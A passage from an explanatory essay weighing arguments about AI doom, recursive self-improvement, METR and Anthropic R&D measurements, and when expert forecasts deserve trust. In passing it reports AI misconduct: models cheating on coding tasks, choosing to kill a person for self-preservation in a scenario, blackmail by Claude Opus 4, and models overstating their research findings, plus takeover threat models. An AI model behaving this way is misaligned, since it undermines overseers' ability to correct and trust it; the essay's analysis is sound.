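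The dates have since moved earlier again, and by November 2026 the group thought AI was ahead of its original scenario. That doesn't show the 2025 model was sound, since a faulty calculation can still give a good answer. Five of titotal's six curves also reached a superhuman coder within about ten years.

### Parables and tests

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not present a simulation that readers could check. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for making no claims that evidence could contradict. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI could plausibly cause explosive growth, so they are not sceptics about rapid change.

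According to the book, training gives AI strange preferences that nobody intended, and a powerful enough AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues looked for evidence in the chapter that explains why, and found an 800-word conversation between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, and effectively no research on real systems. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

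Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about existing AI, not for an example of a murderous superintelligence. Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can learn little from a chatbot's friendliness, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, any coworker who brings cookies to the office would be a poisoner.

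The reply about training is better than the cookie comparison suggests. If a chatbot would behave well whether or not its aims were dangerous, we cannot infer its aims from its good behaviour. We trust the colleague's cookies because we know a great deal about colleagues and very few of them are poisoners. We have no such experience with superintelligent AI. But the reply also means that Yudkowsky and Soares need some other evidence for the dangerous aims.

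Their online appendix offers six examples, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, several models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an imaginary scenario, and blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues call it distinctly human, and rare. But their theory that AI has human drives has a similar weakness. It could explain almost any misconduct, because people have done nearly every bad thing one can think of. Human motives also would not make a superintelligence safe if they were the motives of a blackmailer.

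Barnett and colleagues' objection to the book's comparison with evolution is more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that the results of training an AI are just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts all the connections that determine a neural network's behaviour. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where we can reliably predict what the child will come to believe. If they are right, a system's training should also be a good guide to what it does in unfamiliar situations, and researchers can test that.

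The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary trial and error can make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because a method that works on a weak AI must also work the first time on an AI that could kill everyone. They compare the problem to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, and compare these to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. Both analogies assume an answer to the main question of whether people can learn enough from mistakes with weaker systems to control stronger ones.

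Several parts of the case for AI risk do make predictions that people can check before any catastrophe:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving rapidly | The tasks it can complete keep doubling in length every few months | Progress stalls for several years |
| AI with very different goals will seek power | Capable models given unrelated tasks resist shutdown or gather resources | They rarely do so, even as they become better at planning |
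| Training does not reliably produce the intended aims | Models behave worse as situations become less like their training | Good behaviour carries over to new situations, even when models don't suspect a test |
| Trial and error will not be enough | Safety methods repeatedly fail on the next, more capable generation | The same methods keep working as capability grows |
| A superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone | Nothing short of the event | A long period of living safely alongside one |

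The charge of untestability is fair for the last row and for much of the book, but it doesn't describe the whole field. Carlsmith set out his premises one by one, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025.

A claim can also be true even if nobody can test it yet. Missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory implies that we should have seen some by now. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies this. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that today's AI is still too weak to carry out such a plot, but then they should say roughly when the signs would appear. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two have instead explained each new development after the fact, and that they did not foresee chatbots as capable and friendly as today's.

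### Worldview, sect or faith

Other critics explain why people believe in AI doom. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel (2025) found each side convincing while she was reading it but had trouble holding both in mind at once, which she compares to looking at the drawing that can be either a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that each side was a worldview, a set of assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another and can hide a fault in any one of them. Yudkowsky, for example, told her that superintelligence is our only real hope of colonising the galaxies. Readers who don't share that ambition may weigh the dangers differently.

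In her title, she accuses only the "doomers", but her argument applies equally to people who see AI as a normal technology. A study of podcast interviews by Koçak and colleagues gives some reason to think that the advocates are in fact arguing. On any given topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Pessimists gave slightly more premises for each conclusion, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. The study does support Samuel's worry that parts of the arguments are hidden. About three-quarters of conclusions on both sides depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and values were the kind of premise most often left out.

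A harsher charge is that the advocates' reasoning resembles religion. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) calls the quarrel between AI's enthusiasts and its doomsters "a sectarian disagreement" within one movement, whose members all expect enormous change soon. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's method resembles theology, because the two reason at length about an ideal, all-powerful being and foresee either salvation or extinction. The advocates have sometimes encouraged such comparisons. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) begins with a 2022 online post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

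Steven Pinker opens his November 2026 essay, under the heading "Really? Really?", by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and drones kill the survivors. He notes that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. He also recalls Tom Lehrer's comic song from 1959 about everyone dying together in a nuclear war, though nuclear war was a real danger at the time. The total risk from AI doesn't depend on the one sequence of events in *AI 2027*, although the detail does make the story sound absurd.

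Critics' usual historical comparison is with failed prophecies. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, and many kept their faith when he didn't. People who have forecast superhuman AI for 2027 could react the same way, and postponing the date every year would be a bad sign. So far the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, citing measurements as its reasons, as a forecaster should.

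### When the believer matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Mowshowitz came close to it when he listed the headlines of titotal's other posts, many of them critical of AI hype, and remarked that "it is what it is". Titotal's opinions don't affect whether 4.5 divided by 0.1 is 45, and readers can judge the comparison between training and evolution without considering Mechanize's business.

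Facts about believers become relevant when they ask us to take their word for something. Suppose people in some community would believe in a danger 90% of the time if it were real, but also 80% of the time if it were not, because their friends believe in it. Someone who thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real should raise that estimate only to about 11% on learning that they believe in it. If they would believe in an unreal danger just 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 50%.

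Social pressure can therefore make a group's opinion almost worthless as evidence, and Sempere's worry about who stays to argue is a fair reason to discount the group's p(doom) figures. But it cannot show that the danger is unreal, since in this example no amount of pressure to agree would push the estimate below the original 10%. Psychological explanations can also account for disbelief as well as belief, because a frightening idea may attract some people and lead others to avoid it.

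### False alarms

Many critics point to earlier scares that came to nothing, as Hanson does with automation. Alexander has replied to a version that began with old fears about coffee. He pointed out that people have also worried about things that did happen, so false alarms alone, however many, don't show whether AI is another one. A critic needs to either count the true alarms as well or explain why AI resembles the false ones.

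Past alarms would be hard to count fairly. Some look false because people acted on them, as when governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every past prediction of human extinction must be either wrong or still undecided, so lesser disasters are a better guide. If one alarm in twenty about a new technology proved justified, that would be a good reason to reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it would still leave a 5% risk, the same as Carlsmith's first estimate.

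Cowen has used our ignorance of the future to argue for going ahead with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* mocks him for inferring that if nobody knows what will happen, "it'll be fine".

### Testing the critics' own arguments

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* rewrites three common objections as premises and conclusions. Philosophers and other researchers wrote the paper, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That might have influenced which objections they chose, but anyone can check their reasoning in the paper.

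The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today, such as bias and invasions of privacy. Critics say, for example, that such talk feeds the hype and attracts investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the analysis finds no evidence that fears of extinction caused this. ChatGPT more plausibly caused both the investment and the fear. Politicians had not forgotten current problems either. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. These examples are from 2024 or earlier, and the balance of attention may have changed since. Even if the objection succeeded, the risk could still be real, because the objection concerns how to divide our attention and not how likely extinction is.

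According to the second objection, AI could destroy us only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so we should work on those rather than on superintelligence. In the analysis's hypothetical case, separate groups of researchers each act responsibly, but their results are dangerous in combination. A defender of the objection could call their lack of coordination another human failing, but always answering this way makes the claim true by definition, so no event could count against it. Barnett and colleagues find the same fault in Yudkowsky and Soares.

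The remaining objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. The analysis argues that a superintelligence could manipulate people, earn money on financial markets and find resources without human help. This follows easily from its definition of superintelligence as far better than humans at virtually everything. But the definition doesn't show that the first dangerous system will have all those abilities, and Schmidt's question is reasonable for any system that lacks them.

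The chances that come before superintelligence are harder to dismiss, and the analysis accepts that they matter. It quotes Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice about superintelligence, but they are much less confident than Pinker that people will take it.

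## The case for expecting a break with the past

The argument from recursive self-improvement also supports the rapid-change view, and it is more testable than Yudkowsky and Soares's parables. In 2026 companies and outside evaluators published measurements of several parts of this process. Those who expect a sudden break add that economists have little to teach us about it, because no earlier invention could do its inventors' work.

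### How the loop works

AI researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and decide what the results mean. The loop goes as follows:

1. A company gives its current AI system some of this work.
2. Its researchers test more ideas each month, so they find improvements sooner.
3. They use the improvements to train a new system, which can take over more of the work and do it better.
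4. With that system's help, the company finishes the next one sooner still.

Gains in AI can add to research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates if each gain adds more research than the rising difficulty of the next one uses up, and otherwise slows down.

Suppose AI takes twelve months to double in capability, and each doubling lets it do twice as much research per month. If every doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 12 × 1.6/2 = 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7 months. If every doubling needs 2.5 times as much, the next takes 15 months and the one after that nearly 19. Taken literally, the first case fits infinitely many doublings into five years, much like the curve that titotal criticised in *AI 2027*'s timeline model. In reality something would run short, such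 as chips or electricity, but the argument requires only a few fast doublings before that happens.

Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, states the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%, and multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. In the accelerating example, AI that is 1% better does 1% more research, which makes AI about 1.5% better, so the product is about 1.5 and each round returns more than the last. In the fading example, the product is about 0.76. From a rough calculation using existing data, Wu finds that the real loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves but seem to be getting stronger. The model also allows for AI that gets better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at other valuable work.

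### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

METR defines an AI system's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working hours, that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

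The individual estimates are noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the leading model in March had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long they would take a person. November's harder tasks were partly a response to these problems.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder for questions such as which research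 direction to pursue. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its own data, where the three measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics.

Records from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a date for automated research directly off METR's chart, because the loop has to speed up the work done inside these companies.

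### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the AI Futures Project's November forecast. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power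 did not cause the change. It also found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on such bottlenecks, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. It adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the company's pace had not changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models rule that out.

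A doubled pace also fits either kind of loop. Even if the product of the elasticities is below 1, AI's help makes research faster for a while. The measurement covers one year, which is too short to distinguish a step up to a new steady pace from the start of a runaway.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the doubling means more than it seems to. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she uses it to estimate how much faster software is improving. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power grows no faster than before, the extra speed must come entirely from software. If software provided half of the earlier growth, it would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If it provided two-thirds,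 it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, doubling the labour alone multiplies the pace of discovery by only the square root of two. The range of two to three times the pace therefore requires four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, AI also has to help more and more just to keep the pace doubled. Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work as if AI made them ten times as fast at everything they do.

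That is a striking conclusion to draw from a factor of two, and it relies on a very simple model. If extra labour cannot easily replace chips, the researchers would have to be faster still to produce the doubling, and at some point it would be more reasonable to doubt that AI caused most of it. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. But METR has been sceptical of such reports. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

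Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious about the models of mid-July. It agreed with the company that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had passed the early-warning threshold.

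### How much of the research AI leads

In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Anthropic's own model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A task counted as "led" by AI if AI did most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work,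 but none of it was fully autonomous.

The index has obvious weaknesses. Claude is grading Claude, and the index can jump when many tasks cross the line between "collaborates" and "leads" at about the same time, even if AI's actual contribution rises smoothly. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that matter most, so leading a quarter of the work is compatible with METR's finding that AI cannot yet handle the most important parts alone.

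### A test of invention

In October Epoch AI tested one of those harder parts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation of whether AI models can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose models that had never seen the paper describing it and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

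The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, although they already knew of the method.

This is good evidence that the loop still needs people, but the test was demanding and covered only one invention. Epoch compared the models with a successful method that its human inventors had thought worth publishing. Most human attempts at a new training method would presumably fail the same comparison.

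The result doesn't contradict METR's doubled pace. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose what to try. But relying on people for those choices limits the speed-up until AI can make them as well.

### Byrnes's objection to economics

If AI does pass that ceiling, economists will have to describe a worker that companies can copy. Steven Byrnes argued in August 2025 that economists' training makes them worse at this. He later admitted that he might have overdone the sarcasm and that "worse" would have been a better word than "dumber", but he defended his four points.

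Byrnes's first point is that AGI fits neither "labor" nor "capital", because it combines features of both:

| | Human worker | Ordinary machine | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can learn a new job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs a person to direct it | No | Yes | No |
| How supply grows | Over decades, as people grow up and train | As fast as factories can build it | As fast as factories can build chips, with skills copied at once |

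A firm that has trained one AI accountant can run it on ten thousand more chips within days, which is impossible with a human accountant. Unlike other machines, the AI can also retrain as a lawyer or start a rival firm. The usual reassurance that more capital raises wages assumes that machines need workers to run them. When the machine is itself a worker, extra capital can replace people instead of making them more productive. Jakub Growiec, the economics professor and "self-proclaimed doomer" who sided with Byrnes, proposes dividing the economy into "hardware" and "software" instead of capital and labor. Hardware does physical work and includes human muscles and robots, while software processes information and includes human brains and AI.

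Byrnes next attacks the assumption that markets settle at a stable price. Economists teach that a growing workforce keeps finding useful things to do, so more workers need not make each one less valuable in the long run. They also teach that products get cheaper as firms make more of them. If both rules apply to AGI, making more of it lowers its cost without lowering its value, so firms keep making more. Byrnes's example is an automatic factory that builds a copy of itself from common materials and sunlight, as cyanobacteria already do, and they can double in a day.

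One commenter replied that supply and demand can balance at any moment even if both are growing fast, and that economists are familiar with such cases. Shortages of chips or electricity could also raise costs as production expands. Byrnes agreed that growth wouldn't be infinite, but expected designers to find substitutes for whatever ran short, since brains show that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a thinking machine. The commenter answered that redesigning computers on that scale involves many steps that have to happen one after another. They still disagree about how fast production could expand, which is a question for engineers as much as for economists.

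The third point concerns GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output. Byrnes thinks the world could change beyond recognition, month after month, while GDP grew only modestly. If a new technology is very cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, the technology may add little to GDP however much it changes people's lives. The same commenter accepted that GDP misses free goods such as Wikipedia, but pointed out that real GDP would capture a change that transformed many industries, and it would be hard to transform the world without transforming many industries.

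Byrnes cares most about his last point, that economics courses teach people to think about mutually beneficial trade and forget about violence. Introductory textbooks prove that trading is better than isolation even for the stronger party, but not that it is better than "killing people and taking their stuff", and colonial powers often found that it wasn't. Byrnes says that ordinary people who have seen films about robots ask sensible questions about what an AGI would want and who would hold power, but that students taught to call it "capital" think of an injection-moulding machine and stop asking those questions.

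This is a fair warning about using trade theory to argue that people will be safe, but it doesn't show that AGI would turn violent. That depends on its aims and how well people control it. Economists also study crime and war, so the gap is more in what introductory courses emphasise than in what economists can analyse.

### Silence in the journals

Growiec thinks his colleagues assume that AI will always be a tool, and some people suggest that academic publishing protects this assumption. A psychologist who spent four years in an economics department wrote that leading journals usually reject work that challenges core assumptions, such as the continuity of growth rates, and that ambitious researchers therefore avoid it. Journals also prefer studies with data, and nobody has data on the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. By one reader's rough count, all but about one of the recent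 articles in the *American Economic Review* were empirical.

If so, the lack of papers on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is weak evidence that economists have considered it and found nothing to worry about. Suppose researchers in a field would publish nothing about such AI 90% of the time if it were coming and 95% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought it 50% likely should lower that only to about 49% after finding no papers.

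The evidence for this bias consists of impressions, and nobody in these exchanges offered a count of rejected papers. Another participant called the psychologist's account reductive, and the psychologist conceded that some branches of economics challenge the standard models. Another, more ordinary explanation is that economists rarely write about technologies that are still in the future, such as fusion power.

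Publication bias can explain why some economists are silent about rapid automation, but it cannot explain why others who have studied it, such as Moll and Imas, still expect moderate growth. Many more economists have studied it now than when the complaint first circulated.

### What economists answer

Several of Byrnes's readers objected that he was blaming economics for the views of some economists. One pointed out that his own example of cities that prosper as they fill with people is standard economics. Another quoted Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes had used as an example of the blind spot, as saying that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity, and that none of these alone defines it. Byrnes accepted that economists are no more to blame than other specialists. He thinks military experts tend to treat AGI as another weapon, and people who work on language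 models tend to treat it as another language model.

Growth theory can also represent Byrnes's copyable worker. In some economists' models, including Jones and Tonetti's, machines do all the work and growth explodes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that Anthropic published, models partial automation. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output then grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The same equations produce both results, and the difference comes from how quickly AI improves.

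The literature is growing too. In September, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which publishes much of the leading work in American economics, released *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). Stanford has offered a course on the subject, mostly for graduate students.

These answers largely defeat the claim that economics lacks the concepts, but not Byrnes's narrower complaint about what economists put into their models. He objected that Daron Acemoglu, in his low estimate, takes for granted that no AI technique far beyond today's language models will arrive within ten years. Byrnes thinks an economist may assume this, but should say so in the paper's first sentence, because many AI experts dispute it. He is right, and economists who model explosive growth should be equally open about assuming that such techniques will arrive. His point about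 violence also stands against Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which track output, wages and jobs and so leave out the possibility that an AI seizes power.

### When "your field does not apply" is a fair claim

The rules of any field hold under certain conditions, and an outsider can sometimes see that one of those conditions is about to fail. Anyone who claims this should say which condition will fail, why, and what will happen instead. In the argument about research labour, the condition is that the supply of people limits growth. It fails once AI can do research, and scientific output should then rise with computing power. Economists can examine every step with their own tools.

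The claim can be misused to dismiss whatever the field finds, and so can Byrnes's point about GDP. GDP does miss things, but someone who predicts a transformed world and dismisses ordinary growth figures needs to name another measure in advance, such as energy use or deaths from disease. Byrnes's own timeline would be hard to test. He has said that he expects AGI in 5 to 25 years, or perhaps sooner or later than that, and that he can't bet on its consequences because he expects to be dead if he is right. This wide range is honest, and his points about vocabulary don't depend on a date, but the range doesn't support the claim that the break is only a year or two away.

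Some economists treat the lack of precedent for AGI as proof that it is impossible, but the same reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

The claim about self-improvement is easier to test than most. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If Claude's share of the research rises that far and Anthropic's models are still improving at only about twice their old rate, the rising difficulty of research is cancelling out the extra help. Someone could reply that the benchmarks no longer measure what matters, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR already finds them increasingly saturated. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a better measure before the results come in.

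## When expert knowledge deserves trust

Economists and AI researchers accuse each other of judging a subject they don't understand. Both accusations could be fair, because forecasting rapid change requires knowing both how economies grow and how AI models improve, and few people do. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied when an expert's judgement is worth following. Most of their work isn't about AI, so neither side can claim the other designed it to win this argument.

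### Regular surroundings and quick feedback

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman began with opposite experiences of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often chose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman, as a young man, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he could predict how each would perform, and he stayed confident even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

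Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that certain signs reliably go with what happens next. The expert also needs long practice, with quick, clear feedback on whether their judgements were right. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before a blood test did. Stock traders fail the first, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

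An expert's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions hold, since mistaken intuitions feel just like skilled ones. Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early 20th century had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. Forecasts of rapid AI progress might also be slightly self-fulfilling if they attract investment that speeds up that progress.

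Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. Whether to trust economists about AI is therefore too broad a question, because an economist could be reliable on next year's growth and have no skill in predicting a change in how the economy works.

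Kahneman and Klein describe how skilled firefighters can fail in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding, because years of fighting ordinary fires give them no chance to learn how such a building behaves. Advocates of the rapid-change view think economists are in the same position. The comparison supports their view only if they can show that something equally important has changed in the economy.

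These conditions apply to intuition, but economists also publish models that others can check step by step. A model's inputs still depend partly on judgement. Daron Acemoglu, for example, assumed that no AI technique far beyond today's would arrive within ten years, a judgement on which he had received no feedback.

### How political experts performed

Kahneman and Klein considered long-range political forecasting impossible, largely because of a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and others whose work involved forecasting. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Once a forecaster knew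 as much as an attentive newspaper reader, a doctorate or professorship added almost nothing to accuracy.

How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock called some of them "hedgehogs", because they applied one big idea to everything and often said that an outcome was certain or impossible. The "foxes" used many tools and readily said "maybe". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule, though not by much. Both camps in the AI dispute have hedgehogs, who may derive every forecast from recursive self-improvement or answer every forecast by pointing to bottlenecks.

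The simple rule's success is a good reason to start from existing trends, but weak evidence against a break with the past. A rule that always predicts more of the same will do well until something changes, and it can never predict the change.

Tetlock has rejected the conclusion, which some readers drew from his work, that experts know no more than chimpanzees throwing darts, although he and Gardner had themselves called the average expert only a bit better than the chimpanzee. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with other well-educated forecasters on two topics, using forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The error score in the table is the squared gap between forecast and result, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens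 and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Topic | Average error, specialists | Average error, others | False alarms, specialists | False alarms, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries would become declared nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

A false alarm here is an event that a forecaster thought more likely than not but that didn't happen. Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly did better than the others, but specialists on borders did not. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988, eleven in 1997, and nine border specialists.

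The nuclear specialists can't have learned their skill from frequent feedback, because few countries build a bomb. They may have known which preparations usually come before one. If so, an expert who understands the causes of an event can be worth trusting even when such events are rare. But the border specialists presumably thought they understood causes too, and in 1997 nobody had a record of 25-year forecasts from which to judge which group was more reliable. People who specialise in catastrophic risk from AI could resemble either group. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI is changing fast.

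### Choosing between experts from outside

Most people who have to form an opinion about AI are specialists in neither AI nor economics. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert answers the other's objections;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
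- how people qualified to judge experts rate them, including through degrees and other credentials;
- whether either has an interest in one answer;
- how often each has been right before.

How much to trust an expert can depend heavily on the expert's interests. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI company employees who own shares in their employer gain if investors expect AI to transform the economy, which is a reason to check their growth forecasts against other people's.

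Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Suppose an expert would call a danger real 80% of the time if it were real and 20% if it weren't. Someone who thought the danger 10% likely should raise that to about 31% after hearing the expert call it real. If a second, equally reliable expert who worked independently agrees, the estimate should rise to 64%. If the second expert always repeats the first one's view, the estimate should stay at 31%. It should also stay there if the second expert sometimes disagrees but is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

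Experts in the same field are rarely completely independent of one another, because they usually learn from the same teachers and texts. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula for their own growth estimate, so their moderate forecast and his are weaker evidence together than two unrelated calculations would be. Many AI-risk advocates learned the subject from the same few writers, so their agreement is also weaker evidence.

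In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that novices can't apply such tests properly. Skill in answering objections may show only that someone debates well. Hanson had a similar doubt about the audience vote he won against Yudkowsky. Counting experts doesn't work either unless the novice knows whether they rely on one another too much. All scientists rely on colleagues for results they can't check, and novices need to know the field to tell healthy reliance from herding. Climate sceptics can therefore dismiss any number of climate scientists as victims of groupthink. Levy concludes that people mostly use these tests to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones.

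That seems right about much of the AI dispute. Readers will probably find the sceptical economists more credible if they already trust economists, and the alarmed AI researchers more credible if they already trust AI researchers. Past success is less open to this problem when anyone can see the result. Goldman thought past success might be a novice's best evidence, and he gives the example of an eclipse. Few people can check an astronomer's calculations in advance, but on the day everyone can see whether the sky goes dark. People can check predictions about what AI models will be able to do next year in the same way, unlike predictions of human extinction.

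### Trespassing and legitimate crossings

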